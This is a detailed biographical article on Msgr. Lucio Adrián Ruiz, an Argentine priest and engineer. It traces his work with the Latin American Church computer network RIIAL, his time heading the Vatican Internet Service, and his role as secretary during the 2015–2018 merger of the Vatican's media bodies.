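# Msgr. Lucio Adrián Ruiz: a career in Vatican communications

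## Training as a priest and engineer, and early work in Latin America and Rome

Monsignor Lucio Adrián Ruiz (born 5 March 1965 in Santa Fe, Argentina) is a Catholic priest and engineer who has spent most of his career on the Church's computer networks and media. Since 1 September 2026 he has been Secretary of the Dicastery for the Service of Charity, the Vatican department for the pope's charitable work. The Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments, 30.06.2026* (2026) records his appointment by Pope Leo XIV. He is known mainly for his two previous jobs. He ran the Vatican Internet Service, the technical office behind the pope's website, and from 2015 to 2026 he was the second-ranking official of the department that merged the Vatican's separate media.

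The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church under the pope, while Vatican City State is the territory. The pope governs through the Roman Curia, a body of departments called dicasteries, each comparable to a ministry. There are 16, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican announces leadership changes in 3 dicasteries; Sister Smerilli named a prefect*. Older departments were often called "congregations" or "pontifical councils", and Ruiz worked with one of each.

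A prefect heads a dicastery, and a secretary ranks second. According to Victoria Cardiel (2026) in *Pope Leo strengthens Roman Curia with new appointments in key Vatican dicasteries*, the secretary directs daily operations and coordinates the technical and administrative work. So a secretary can run much of a department without final authority over it, which makes it hard to separate Ruiz's decisions from those of the prefects above him.

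### Education and teaching

Ruiz became a priest of the archdiocese of Santa Fe on 30 September 1990, at the age of 25. The exact date comes from Catholic-Hierarchy's database entry, *Father Lucio Adrian Ruiz*. The fullest source for his degrees and early posts is a short official biography on the speakers' page for *High Level Session II*, a session on digital rights at the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy. The biography gives only the years of his birth and ordination and the date he moved to the new communications department, June 2015, so any account of the order of his degrees and earlier jobs is partly guesswork.

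Ruiz holds a licentiate in dogmatic theology, the study of the Church's doctrines, from the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome. A licentiate is a postgraduate Church degree one step below the doctorate. He wrote his thesis in the theology of communication, which treats communication as part of what the Church is and does, and not only as a practical skill. Leticia Soberón Mainero, a colleague of Ruiz's in Latin America, describes the field's usual starting point in *La Red Informática de la Iglesia en América Latina (RIIAL) como espacio*. She writes that since the Second Vatican Council of the 1960s, the Church has become more aware that to evangelise is to communicate, and that Christ's command to preach to everyone gave it a communicative task from its beginning. This is her summary of the field and may not match the argument of Ruiz's thesis.

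His other two degrees are a master's in business administration and a doctorate from the biomedical engineering programme at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid's school of telecommunications engineering. It is unclear from the biography whether the master's also came from Madrid. Biomedical engineering is an unusual qualification for a Vatican webmaster, and none of his known posts has been medical. The school's focus on telecommunications is probably more relevant to his work.

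Ruiz may also have done some earlier technical study. Around 2010 the journalist Gianluca Biccini interviewed him about the Vatican's website. According to the introduction to the Czech version, Církev.cz's *Jedním klikem do papežova domu*, Ruiz studied his technical field in Argentina as well as in Spain. His official biography lists no Argentine degree, so this may refer to courses or to a qualification that he later left off the list.

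Ruiz also taught digital technologies at the University of the Holy Cross, where he had taken his theology degree, and "meta-languages of communication" at the Instituto Teológico Pastoral, a Church institute for theology and pastoral work in Colombia. The official biography gives no dates for either post, but at the time of the interview of about 2010 he was lecturing on computing-related subjects at two Roman universities and in Bogotá. The second Roman university was probably the Pontifical Gregorian. *El santafesino Lucio Ruiz fue designado por el Papa León XIV* (2026), an article in his home city's newspaper, El Litoral, lists him as an invited professor there.

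### RIIAL and the Latin American bishops

His early work in Latin America centred on the Red Informática de la Iglesia en América Latina (RIIAL), or Computer Network of the Church in Latin America. RIIAL has always been a group of people and Church institutions that share computer services and help one another use them, more than a single system of cables and servers.

Soberón Mainero, who was RIIAL's general coordinator, dates the idea to around 1986, well before the internet reached the general public. It came out of talks between Darío Castrillón and Enrique Planas. Castrillón was a Colombian bishop and secretary general of CELAM, the council through which the bishops of Latin America work together. Planas worked at the Pontifical Council for Social Communications, then the Vatican's media office, and later led RIIAL until 2006. They wanted to give the bishops, who did a great deal of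 joint work across a very large continent, a better way to exchange documents and messages. By about 2008, Soberón Mainero reports, RIIAL was present in practically every national bishops' conference in Latin America.

By then RIIAL's purpose had widened. Its organisers promoted email in particular, above all in the poorest communities. They encouraged local networks to set up common services for internal communication and evangelisation. For the whole continent, they built document archives, news agencies, an observatory that followed developments on the internet, training courses and centres for writing software, all of which any bishops' conference could use. Soberón Mainero compares this to a cooperative, and to a common table where each member puts down what it has and takes from what the others have brought. The arrangement would have appealed to a poor diocese, which could hardly pay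 for its own programmers but could use a program that somebody had already written for the Church elsewhere.

A digital service is of no use to people who cannot connect to it, and the gap between them and connected users threatened to widen as the web improved. RIIAL's members took up this problem at their tenth continental meeting, in Tegucigalpa, Honduras, from 17 to 21 September 2007. Soberon Mainero described it afterwards in an article for the Italian bishops' computer service. Ordinary users were beginning to publish their own text, photographs and video on the web, but this required a good connection and good equipment, which in Latin America only the better-off in the cities had. Many villages had no infrastructure, many poor suburbs had no money, and some of the people the Church wanted to reach had never seen a computer.

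The meeting decided that RIIAL should be a "bridge", in her word, rather than simply redesign all the Church's websites along the new lines. Its members would help more people to get online and find other ways to bring the benefits to those who could not. The projects that followed included more participatory websites and a search engine for Catholic material, as well as a study of free software, the development of diocesan networks, and a search for solutions for communities with few resources. She was one of the organisers, and her article, written soon after the meeting, is a list of intentions. It doesn't count the dioceses or parishes that RIIAL had connected, so it is much better evidence of the network's aims than of its success.

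Ruiz was RIIAL's technical coordinator. His official biography gives the title but no duties or dates. Judging by the services RIIAL offered, the job presumably covered the shared software, email and technical support that its member churches relied on.

His presence at its meetings is better documented. At Tegucigalpa, he and Soberón Mainero spoke about the roots of the RIIAL spirit and tried to reinterpret them in light of the new web. The talk required somebody who already knew the network well, so he must have been involved for some time before 2007. According to Agenzia Fides' *10th Continental Meeting of the Computer Network of the Church*, more than 60 representatives from Latin America and Europe attended, and the guests included Cardinal Jorge Bergoglio, then archbishop of Buenos Aires. Bergoglio later became Pope Francis and in 2015 gave Ruiz the second-highest post in Vatican communications.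 Their attendance does not show that they knew each other by then, but they were moving in the same circle nearly eight years before the appointment.

Ruiz also attended the next continental meeting, held in Bogotá from 3 to 5 June 2009 with representatives from 20 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean. Agenzia Fides' *11th Continental Encounter of the RIIAL* lists him only as a member of RIIAL. He may have given up the technical coordination by then, or the agency may have used a looser label. Archbishop Claudio Maria Celli, president of the Pontifical Council for Social Communications, praised RIIAL there as a pioneer both in understanding digital media and in trying to bring them to people excluded by the digital gap. His council was one of the meeting's organisers, so his praise was not an independent assessment.

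Ruiz was also computing adviser to the Argentine bishops' conference, executive secretary of CELAM's systems office in Bogotá and, in the biography's term, a "collaborator" of the Pontifical Council for Social Communications. He therefore worked at some point for both of the bodies that had started RIIAL and for one of the national conferences that used it. None of these jobs is dated. El Litoral places the Latin American work before his arrival at the Vatican. That order is probably roughly right, but his appearances in 2007 and 2009 suggest that he kept up his Latin American ties after he began working in Rome.

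### The Nuestra Señora de Guadalupe centre

Ruiz was president of the Nuestra Señora de Guadalupe centre, a RIIAL member institution based in Santa Fe, his home city. Its tasks were to train the people who looked after computers for the Church and to write software for the Church's own needs. The biography does not give dates for his presidency either. The centre was in touch with technicians elsewhere in Latin America by 1999 and was still part of RIIAL in June 2009.

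Soberón Mainero examined closely how that contact worked, using the centre's network as a case in her doctoral research. She wanted to know whether people who work together online develop what the media theorist Derrick de Kerckhove called "connective intelligence". She defined this as a process in which a motivated group shares knowledge, analysis and proposals through networked computers, and reaches results that its members can apply in their own surroundings. She hypothesised that it needed access to a networked computer, motivation to take part, common goals and institutional support.

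To test this, she compared three groups. The first was the Guadalupe centre's network of 90 members, or "nodes", whose emails from 1999 to 2005 she studied. The second was a national network of diocesan technicians in Ecuador, with 21 nodes, whose online chats she studied over a year. The third, a kind of control, was 49 users of discussion forums on the Catholic website catholic.net, who had no comparable organisation behind them. She divided the messages into items and sorted each into one of six types: plain exchanges such as greetings; emotions, values and expressions of faith; descriptions of facts; analysis of a situation; creative proposals; and the organisation of work, which also included items of more than one kind. The Guadalupe emails yielded 746 items, the Ecuadorian chats 792 and the forums 190.

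The centre's network was the most businesslike of the three. Its emails had fewer greetings and expressions of feeling, and it scored higher on creative proposals. Soberón Mainero concluded that it was at a more advanced stage of development than the other two. She added that its director and support staff were in constant conversation with technicians across the continent.

This is favourable to the centre, but she was studying a network that she helped to run. The Guadalupe data came from emails sent by the coordinator, so they show little of what the 90 members said to each other, a limit she acknowledges. Some of the contrast with Ecuador could also come from the medium, since people tend to chat more loosely than they write emails. Half of her hypothesis also failed, because the catholic.net users showed the main forms of connective intelligence too, despite lacking clear common goals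 and institutional support. She concluded that computer access and motivation were probably enough. The study therefore gives no strong reason to credit the centre's management, or the Church's backing, for the quality of the exchange. It also refers to the director only by title, so it does not show how much of the daily work Ruiz did himself.

### The Congregation for the Clergy

In Rome, Ruiz was systems manager at the Congregation for the Clergy, the department of the Curia responsible for priests and deacons. He spent "a number of years" there and had two main projects, according to the introduction to a November 2013 interview with him that the blog Clerical Whispers reposted.

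One was the congregation's website, clerus.org, which he built. Its address put it outside the .va domain that the Vatican Internet Service managed.

The other was a series of theological teleconferences, for which he handled the technical side. Each connected invited theologians around the world for a single morning, so that they could hold a discussion without flying to Rome. The links between distant places had to stay up for the whole event.

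The interview includes no audience figures or years for the website or the teleconferences. The official biography doesn't date this job either, but places it before his time as head of the Vatican Internet Service.

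## Running the Vatican's internet service

The Vatican Internet Service ran the Holy See's websites under .va, the Vatican's own internet domain, and supplied Vatican offices with internet access and e-mail. Ruiz became its head in about 2009. By then it had about twenty staff, its own servers and a very large website. Sister Judith Zoebelein, an American Franciscan, had done much of the groundwork.

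### The service before Ruiz

Zoebelein came to Rome in 1991 to look after the Vatican's first personal computers. In an interview with Felix Neumann (2021), *There is room for technology in God's plan*, she recalled that she and Joaquín Navarro-Valls, the pope's press officer, began thinking about a website in 1994. Navarro-Valls took the idea to John Paul II, who agreed at once. The site, a single page with a picture of the pope, his Christmas message and an e-mail address, opened on Christmas Day 1995. Ruffini (2020) confirms the date in *Vatican.va at 25*.

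*Between Eternity and Actualization* (de Vaujany, 2006), a case study based on interviews with the people who ran the Vatican's media, reports that the page drew 300,000 people from 70 countries in its first 48 hours. Thousands of them wrote to the pope, and many sent recipes for chicken soup because news had just come out that he had the flu. The Vatican had assigned nobody to reply.

The Vatican launched a much fuller site at Easter 1997, with more than 1,200 documents in six languages on a parchment-coloured background. It also set up its own servers to replace Telecom Italia's hosting, so the internet office became the Vatican's internet provider as well as its web designer. By the end of 2005 the site had over 60,000 documents.

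However, de Vaujany found that several Vatican bodies were avoiding the service. Vatican Radio, the museums, the library and the Pontifical Council for Social Communications all had sites outside .va. People at the radio and the council complained of slow connections and of needing permission for everything, and those at the radio doubted that such a small office could handle a weekend breakdown. Ruiz had faced this problem as a customer, since his own site, clerus.org, was also outside .va.

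### When he became head

The introduction to a 2013 interview from the news site Vatican Insider, reposted by Clerical Whispers, gives both 1997 and 2009 as the year Ruiz took charge of the service. Anne Brazao also gives 1997 in an article for the computer company Dell, but her account of his time as webmaster is so close to the interview that she probably took the date from there, so her article adds little support.

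The earlier date is very unlikely. Fernando Vérgez Alzaga, now a cardinal, became head of the office in June 2004 and director of telecommunications for Vatican City State on 10 January 2008, according to his official Holy See Press Office biography, *VÉRGEZ ALZAGA Card. Fernando, L.C*. The Catholic Herald's *Pope names Legionary priest to No. 2 spot at Vatican governing office* puts his start as head of the office ten years earlier, which is probably a mistake because the office had no official status until 1996.

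Zoebelein was also still the public face of the website in February 2007, when Webster (2007), in *Scobleizer*, introduced her as the "Sister" behind it. It is unclear how she and Vérgez shared the work, but there is no obvious position above them that Ruiz could have held. His official biography lists all his posts in Latin America and at the Congregation for the Clergy before the internet service.

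The later date, 2009, fits much better. It comes a year after Vérgez's promotion, and in the interview it appears with the odd job title "Head Office", which is also in the Internet Governance Forum's biography of Ruiz. The phrase looks like a literal translation of "Capo Ufficio" (head of office), his title in the Holy See Press Office's *Nomine nella Segreteria per la Comunicazione* (2015), so the interviewer probably took 2009 from Ruiz's CV. The earlier date may be a confusion with the relaunch of the website, which Ruiz places in 1997 in the same interview. He could also have done some work for the service from that year without running it.

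The exact date of Ruiz's appointment is unknown, and it may have been in 2008. He was certainly in charge by August 2010 and was still managing the office in August 2015, according to Vatican Radio's *Msgr Ruiz on the Pope, the Church and the digital divide* (2015). Francis (2015) had ordered the office's absorption into a new communications department two months earlier. Ruiz therefore headed the office for about six years, not eighteen, and other people were responsible for the launch and the 1997 site.

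### Who did what

The service belonged to the telecommunications directorate of Vatican City State, although it mainly published for the Holy See. Ruiz therefore worked under the directorate's head, Vérgez, who had previously run the service himself, until Vérgez moved to a higher post in August 2013.

The individual dicasteries and the Secretariat of State, which coordinates the Curia and conducts the Holy See's diplomacy, were responsible for the websites' content, which Ruiz did not control. When one of them had a papal speech ready, for example, it went to the service's documentation and graphics team, which laid out the page and put it on vatican.va, in real time and in several languages where possible. From August 2009 the service also recorded Vatican television's broadcasts of papal events and filed the videos in the relevant sections of the site.

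A separate technical team provided the internet connections, e-mail and other online services. In the 2010 interview with the Vatican newspaper L'Osservatore Romano, which Církev.cz published in Czech, Ruiz compared the two teams to two lungs in one body.

The office also designed and built sites for other parts of the Vatican. Larger sites, such as Vatican Radio's, had more autonomy, and the Pontifical Council for Social Communications ran the news site news.va. The service came closest to producing content itself when it digitised the speeches of past popes, which Ruiz described as slow work.

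Ruiz firmly believed that the pope's website should be a place to see and hear the pope, not a chat, a social network or a mailbox. He compared it to the window from which the pope leads the Angelus, the Sunday midday prayer, where people do not expect a conversation. He thought far too many people would want to write, which the flood of messages in 1995 bears out. He also had a theological reason, which was that the pope has a mission to the whole Church, while personal contact with each believer is the task of priests and bishops. A website that seemed to offer a direct line to the pope might make their role look unimportant.

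Ruiz was not quite right when he said in 2013 that popes had received e-mail addresses only for special events. The Vatican's first web page had one, and Vérgez created public addresses for both John Paul II and Benedict XVI in 2005, according to the Catholic Herald.

Zoebelein wanted more exchange, and told Neumann that people should be able to send the Church questions through vatican.va, and that a team should answer them or find somebody in the local church who could. Ruiz's theological objection largely doesn't apply to her idea, because it would send people towards their local clergy. The practical objection still applies, since somebody would have to pay for the team.

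### Staff and traffic

In 2010 Ruiz had 21 staff and a site of 500,000 pages in eight languages. Eleven more websites, including L'Osservatore Romano's, were waiting to go online. By November 2013 his staff had grown to about thirty, still few for the thirty .va sites they looked after, and at least ten more sites were in preparation.

The traffic figures are harder to interpret. In 2010 Ruiz gave an average of three million a day, which Catholic News Agency (2010) reported as visits and Vatican Radio's *Revamped Vatican web site may feature Arabic, Russian versions* (2010) as hits. In the interview, he explained that these were contacts, and that one visitor might account for several in a day. His office was introducing a new system to count individual people.

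Earlier figures were higher. De Vaujany reported about 10 million hits a day in 2005, and Zoebelein spoke of 11 to 15 million visits a day in an interview summarised in *La hermana Judith Zoebelein, webmaster del Vaticano*. It seems more likely that the office counted differently than that the site lost most of its audience before 2010. A "hit" normally means a request for one file, so a page with nine pictures can produce ten hits.

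Ruiz gave no daily average in 2013. He listed the ten countries that sent the most visitors, beginning with the United States, Italy and Spain, and said that traffic was heaviest between 3 p.m. and midnight Rome time. The countries, their order and the hours are the same as in 2010, so he may have been repeating the older statistics.

### Planning for peaks

A website needs enough capacity for its busiest hour, which a daily average doesn't show. The Vatican's site is busiest when a pope dies, when the cardinals elect a new one, and during major ceremonies. When John Paul II died in 2005, before Ruiz's time, traffic rose from about 10 million hits a day to over 50 million.

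Ruiz gave the example of John Paul II's beatification in 2011, the last step before sainthood. He said more than twelve million people used the Vatican's websites over two days. That was a huge load if he meant individual people, but if the figure counted contacts, as the 2010 figure did, it works out at about six million a day, only double the normal level.

Brazao treats the beatification as a test of how quickly the service could expand, and adds that two million people came to the Vatican without warning to say goodbye to the late pope. That sounds like the mourning after John Paul's death in 2005. The Vatican sets the date of a beatification in advance, so Ruiz's staff had time to prepare, unlike their predecessors in 2005.

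The office could only partly plan for the conclave of March 2013. Benedict XVI's resignation gave it a few weeks' notice, but nobody could know on which day the new pope would appear. Ruiz said his office had made the system ten times more powerful over the past year and twenty times more powerful during the conclave. Most likely, it added a large reserve of capacity for the election and then kept about half of it. Ruiz reported that visitor numbers rose a great deal under Francis, so the office would have needed some of that capacity afterwards.

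He didn't explain what he was measuring, which could have been servers, bandwidth or the number of people the sites could serve at once. He also didn't say how close demand came to the limit or whether the pages slowed down. There is good reason to think he planned for far more than ordinary traffic, but not enough information to judge how well the plan worked.

### Attacks

In 2010, people tried to break into the Vatican's systems every day, and Ruiz said they included both amateurs and professionals. His office worked with Interpol and the Italian telecommunications police, and it relied heavily on commercial security firms. He believed these firms made a special effort out of respect for the pope.

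He also thought that security should not hold up the work. In 2013 he compared it to walking down a street, where people have to pay attention but keep walking. This is a reasonable attitude for an office whose purpose is to publish, although e-mail needs stricter protection than a public speech. He did not say in either interview how many attacks there were or how many succeeded, so his defences are difficult to assess.

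The telecommunications directorate now has a Security Operation Centre to protect the network against malicious activity, according to Vatican City State's *Internet Service Provider*. That source gives no date for the centre, so it may have been set up after Ruiz left.

### Slow connections and the redesign

Ruiz wanted people in countries without broadband to be able to read the pope's words. In 2013 he said that "we can't go over the top with technology" without considering the poor. He was applying an old concern of RIIAL's to the Vatican's pages. In practice, this favours plain text, which loads quickly on a slow connection, over video and elaborate graphics. He didn't mention a specific rule, such as a maximum page size.

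In 2010, Ruiz announced a redesign of vatican.va. He wanted to renew the site's appearance and structure, but warned that this would take a long time because the site had half a million pages. The plan grew out of questions about how the pope's ministry should be present online and how the Vatican could better understand the internet's language and culture.

Some of the smaller promises were kept fairly soon. Blitz Quotidiano (2011) reported that L'Osservatore Romano got its new website on 19 April 2011, with support from Ruiz's service and the computer company Everett. A Spanish agency did the technical work when the newspaper redesigned the site in December 2013, but the newspaper's writer Piero Di Domenicantonio thanked the internet office for its help with both versions. Ruiz had also hoped to add Arabic and Russian to vatican.va but said staffing was the difficulty. The Arabic version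 appeared in May 2014, according to Wikipedia's article *Vatican.va*. Russian was still not among the nine languages that CathNews listed in 2025.

Another plan was to put the main documents of every pope online, as the site then covered only those since 1900. Ruiz still called this a dream in 2013. By June 2025 the site had information on all 267 popes, according to *New pope, new page* (Gussie, 2025), though not necessarily all their main documents.

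The redesign took fifteen years. The parchment background from Zoebelein's time disappeared only on 26 May 2025, according to Aleteia's *Vatican website gets a major overhaul* (2025). Catholic News Agency's *Vatican refreshes official website for first time in nearly 30 years* exaggerates a little, because the site had gained new menus and a search engine by 2005 and a feed of Francis's tweets by 2014. But its basic look stayed the same throughout Ruiz's time as head. His concern for slow connections may have been one reason to leave it alone, though the number of pages was probably a bigger one.

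Four days after Francis died in April 2025, the Vatican asked Juan Carlos Ytō, a Peruvian graphic designer, to lead the redesign of its website. He had a few weeks for a job he would normally expect to take six months to a year. The new homepage was only one stage of the work, and the Dicastery for Communication said in a statement carried by Independent Catholic News' *Vatican's official website has new look* that it was still moving the site's archive into a renewed portal.

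Gussie reported that visitors generally found the new site easier to use. Luis Martínez, a Spanish web designer, liked it overall but criticised its poor keyboard navigation and the lack of options for larger text and higher contrast, which people with disabilities may need. The dicastery credited Ytō, its documentation group and its computing team. It did not mention Ruiz, by then its secretary, so it is unclear how involved he was in carrying out the plan he had announced in 2010.

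## Merging nine Vatican media bodies into one

Ruiz's internet service was one of nine Vatican media bodies in 2015, and far from the biggest. Pentin's *Vatican Creates Commission to Improve Communications* reports that Vatican Radio, which the Jesuits ran, had more than 400 staff and broadcast in 45 languages. The offices worked independently, and many duplicated each other's work.

Translation was the most obvious duplication. Vatican Radio, L'Osservatore Romano, the Secretariat of State and the Vatican Information Service, a news service based in the press office, often made separate translations of the same text. Seán-Patrick Lovett, then head of the radio's English section, thought one translation department for all the media would make sense, because translating took up time his staff needed for programmes.

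The other problem was cost. Cardinal George Pell, who headed the Vatican's Secretariat for the Economy, wanted substantial savings, though he said reaching as many people as possible mattered more. He believed the radio's audience was shrinking, which some of its staff strongly disputed. Dario Edoardo Viganò, the Italian priest who later led the reform, told the Jesuit magazine America that the need for an overhaul went back to the 1990s. He said the Jubilee of 2000, John Paul II's illness and Benedict XVI's difficult relations with the media had delayed it.

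### Planning the merger

The Vatican Media Committee began work in July 2014 under Chris Patten, a British politician and former chairman of the BBC Trust. Six of its eleven members were outside experts and five, including Ruiz, worked at the Vatican, as Vatican Information Service (2014) reported. The outside experts included Leticia Soberón, Ruiz's former colleague at RIIAL. The committee had twelve months to propose reforms but no power to carry them out, according to National Catholic Register's *Cardinal Pell Announces More Curial Reforms*.

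The pope's council of cardinal advisers studied the committee's final report in mid-April 2015. On 23 April Francis appointed a smaller commission to plan how to carry it out. Vatican Information Service's *New commission for Vatican communications* (2015) lists its five members. Viganò, then director of the Vatican Television Centre, was chairman. The others were Ruiz, Paul Tighe of the Pontifical Council for Social Communications, the Jesuit editor Antonio Spadaro, and Paolo Nusiner, who managed the Italian bishops' newspaper, Avvenire. Only Ruiz and Tighe had also served under Patten.

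Two of the commission's five members were not Italian, since Tighe is Irish and Ruiz is Argentine. Pentin reported that some observers regretted the presence of only one non-Italian, which was a miscount. GCatholic's *Committee for the reform for the Vatican Media* gives Ruiz's nationality correctly, as did the London weekly The Tablet in June 2015, although it garbled his name. The complaint still had some basis, because the commission had an Italian majority and no women.

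Francis created the Secretariat for Communication by motu proprio on 27 June 2015, and it started work two days later. Vatican Information Service (2015) published the text with the first appointments. Viganò became prefect, Ruiz secretary and Nusiner director general. Giacomo Ghisani, who had handled legal and international affairs at Vatican Radio and sat on Patten's committee, became Nusiner's deputy. All four had therefore helped to plan the new department.

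It is difficult to tell which ideas were Ruiz's. The Vatican had not published Patten's report when the second commission started work, and Tighe would not give details of the commission's plans. Early in 2016, Viganò told reporters that he had taken up all of the Patten committee's proposals, according to National Catholic Register's *Vatican Official Outlines Communications Reform*. If so, much of the design came from an eleven-member group that included Ruiz.

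The nine bodies were to join in stages. Viganò gave the timetable in an interview with Cardinale (2016) for Avvenire:

| Body | Planned date | Progress by early 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Pontifical Council for Social Communications | By December 2015 | Joined on time |
| Holy See Press Office | By December 2015 | Joined on time |
| Vatican Internet Service | By December 2015 | Joined on time |
| Vatican Radio | By December 2016 | Joined on 1 January 2017 |
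| Vatican Television Centre | By December 2016 | Joined at about the same time as the radio |
| L'Osservatore Romano | 2017 | Still to join |
| Vatican printing press | 2017 | Still to join |
| Photographic Service | 2017 | Still to join |
| Vatican Publishing House | 2017 | Still to join |

### How Viganò and Ruiz divided the work

On 6 September 2016, Francis approved the *Statutes of the Secretariat for Communication* for a three-year trial. Under the statutes, the prefect directed and represented the department. The secretary helped him, managed the staff and activities that the prefect assigned to him, and coordinated the department's five offices. He also had to make sure that the offices followed the general guidelines that he and the prefect had agreed with their directors.

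Ruiz directly ran one of the five, the General Affairs Office, which handled administration, staff management and training, internal procedures, contracts, copyright, technical production and supplies. Viganò ran the Editorial Office himself for the time being. Broadly, Viganò decided what the media should publish and defended the reform in public, while Ruiz managed the internal organisation. Viganò gave most of the interviews, so the published accounts may understate what Ruiz did.

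Ruiz described some of his own work to Brazao for her article for Dell. The Vatican cut its data centres from 14 to one, mainly through virtualisation, which lets one physical machine do the work of several. Ruiz also introduced "hyperconverged" systems, which combine computing, storage and networking in a single package. The Vatican ended up with less equipment, which used less space and energy.

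This is plausible, since organisations that had each bought their own equipment would have had a lot to combine. But Dell sells this kind of technology, and its article gives no costs, dates or reliability figures. The department also had a Technology Office with its own director, who presumably did much of the work.

Brazao also reports that the changes affected more than 600 people, who needed training in the new technology. This part of the reform is easier to attribute to Ruiz, because his General Affairs Office was responsible for training. Viganò told Cardinale that staff training had restarted after a gap of years, and that the department was running team-building seminars with the business school of Luiss, a university in Rome. It is unclear how many of the 600 completed a course, or how useful the courses were. Some employees later complained that they had taken on duties they had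 not been trained for. If they were right, Ruiz was probably partly responsible.

### Radio, television and Vatican News

Vatican Radio was the hardest body to absorb. *Reform of the Vatican media, a difficult search for a new path* (Gęsiak, 2017) reports that nearly 350 of the roughly 650 people in Vatican media worked there. In 2016 the department put the radio and the television centre under a common administration. On 1 January 2017 the radio stopped being an independent institution, and the Jesuits lost formal responsibility for a station they had run for more than 85 years.

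Francis wanted a more drastic change than keeping the old bodies and making them cooperate, for example by sharing translators. In a May 2017 speech to the department, published in the Holy See Press Office's *Audience of the Holy Father with the participants* (2017), he said he was building an entirely new institution and that reform required "a little 'violence'", of a good kind. He argued that words, pictures and sound had once needed separate channels but now all travelled as the same digital code. This is a stronger argument for sharing equipment than for sharing editors, since a newspaper reader in Rome and a radio listener in a remote African village may still want different things.

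Viganò planned a "content hub", where journalists would produce material once for use as text, video, audio and photographs in many languages. He took the idea from Disney. Gęsiak objected that Disney exists to make money and the Church does not. Viganò answered that the Vatican needed some model of efficient production and could adapt this one to its own mission. That seems fair, because a charity can also waste money on duplicated work.

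Viganò told the magazine *America* that a single translation unit was not yet on the agenda. He planned to pool resources so that major documents would appear quickly in many languages, including Chinese and Arabic. The Secretariat of State would still issue the only official translations of the pope's speeches. The first stages of the merger did not fully address translation, the best-known example of duplication.

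The main public result was the Vatican News website. Viganò had hoped to open it by Easter 2017, but it opened on 16 December. It combined the radio's six major languages with Vatican television's broadcasts, and the other language editions were to follow in 2018, according to National Catholic Register's *Vatican Communications Reboot Continues, With Launch of New Website* (2018). The consultancy Accenture set up the platform. The Vatican considered it a success, with 4 million users across four social networks. Some of these users probably already followed the older media, since the radio's English Facebook page alone had almost 700,000 "likes" in 2015.

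By then the merger of the last four bodies was behind schedule. The editor and senior staff of L'Osservatore Romano were quietly resisting it, Robert Mickens reported in CathNews New Zealand's *Reformed communications, Vatican-style* (2018). But by June 2026 the newspaper, the publishing house and the printing press were all part of the department, according to *A Vatican First* (2026) in The Tablet, the Brooklyn diocesan newspaper.

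### Jobs and money

Viganò promised to cut costs without redundancies, and Francis decreed that the reorganisation should not lead to layoffs. By about the start of 2017, Viganò said he had saved three million euros. Part of this came from e-mailing the daily press bulletin to journalists instead of printing it.

Mickens reported that, despite the promise, Viganò had encouraged some employees to retire early, let go others who were not on permanent contracts, and stopped part-time staff from claiming overtime. This did not necessarily break the pope's rule, which may have applied only to permanent staff.

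Viganò put the workforce at 700 early in 2016, probably a rounded figure, and at about 650 that September. By November 2024 it was about 570, the director of the press office told Catholic News Service (*Pope asks Vatican media to reduce spending as they share the Gospel*, 2024). That was about an eighth smaller than in September 2016.

It is less clear whether the merger saved much money. Catholic News Service put the cost of Vatican communications at about 40 million euros in 2021, and the deficit after revenues at 27.5 million in 2023. For 2024, the Secretariat for the Economy's *2024 Consolidated Financial Statement* (2025) lists 45.5 million euros under "communication of message". The 2021 and 2024 totals may not cover exactly the same things, and inflation could account for some of the increase. Without a comparable total from before the merger, they cannot show what keeping nine separate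 bodies would have cost. In October 2024 Francis told the department to save more and find other sources of funds, because the Holy See could not go on supporting it at the same level.

### Short-wave radio

Critics feared from the beginning that an emphasis on digital media would harm people in poorer countries. Short-wave radio travels very long distances, and listeners need only a simple receiver, not an internet connection. The Vatican had steadily cut its short-wave transmissions by early 2018, although they still reached parts of sub-Saharan Africa, southern Asia and Central America. A radio employee told the National Catholic Register that the station had lost some of its audiences and that many people had complained.

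Francis had insisted in May 2017 that the Vatican had "never abandoned" short wave. He said the department was rationalising the service to take account of countries with limited technology, particularly in Africa. His statement is compatible with the employee's, since a broadcaster can drop many transmissions and keep others, but it does not address the complaint of a listener who can no longer pick up the signal.

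Brazao's article, apparently paraphrasing Ruiz, also describes short wave as vital for followers in less technologically advanced countries. This fits his earlier concern for people on slow internet connections. It is unclear whether he opposed any of the cuts.

### Consultation and morale

Some people involved in the planning complained in 2015 that the reformers had consulted too few people. They had not even consulted Federico Lombardi, the Jesuit who directed both the press office and Vatican Radio. The radio had some say through Ghisani, but he was not its head.

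Viganò told Cardinale that the department had held more than 180 study sessions in a year, with groups drawn from the different bodies. He also told America magazine that hundreds of hours had been spent in meetings "trying to explain what is happening". The meetings were a serious effort to keep staff informed, but some staff felt they could not change the plan, as consultation would have allowed. Christopher Altieri, a news editor who left Vatican Radio at the end of 2017 after twelve years, believed the reformers had wanted to sweep away the old system from the first day. Another employee told the Register that people who gave advice were usually told they were obstructive or disloyal.

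Mickens described malaise and confusion among the staff, some of whom Viganò had moved between offices several times in a short period. He called Viganò one of the most unpopular officials in the Curia. Viganò acknowledged the resistance and asked for patience from long-serving employees, who he said struggled to understand how the industry had changed. He conceded that it could be hard to see the need for many new skills as an opportunity.

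Opinion among the staff was divided. Some employees were glad that colleagues with jobs for life now had to work harder and learn new skills. Others liked the closer focus on the pope and the Church, in place of general world news. Altieri worried that this focus would do harm. He said officials had damaged the journalists' credibility by withholding transcripts of the pope's unscripted remarks and then releasing altered versions.

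Mickens blamed Viganò, and Altieri blamed "the reformers" in general. Neither singled out Ruiz. This may be because Viganò was the public face of the reform, so the omission does not clear Ruiz of responsibility for how the department treated its staff.

### Viganò's resignation and the interim of 2018

Viganò lost his post over a letter from Benedict XVI. On 12 March 2018 he launched an eleven-volume series on Francis's theology and read aloud from the letter, in which the retired pope praised the continuity between the two pontificates. According to the National Catholic Reporter, a photograph of the letter sent to the media had two lines obscured at the bottom of the first page. Viganò had also left out a passage in which Benedict criticised the choice of the German theologian Peter Hünermann as an author. Hünermann had criticised both Benedict and John Paul II, according to ANSA (2018).

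The Vatican released the full text several days later. The affair was especially embarrassing because Francis had recently devoted his annual message on the media to denouncing "fake news", as PBS pointed out. Viganò offered his resignation in a letter dated 19 March, saying he did not want his presence to delay or damage the reform. Vatican News (2018) reported that Francis accepted it two days later "not without some effort" and kept him in the department as an adviser with the title of assessor.

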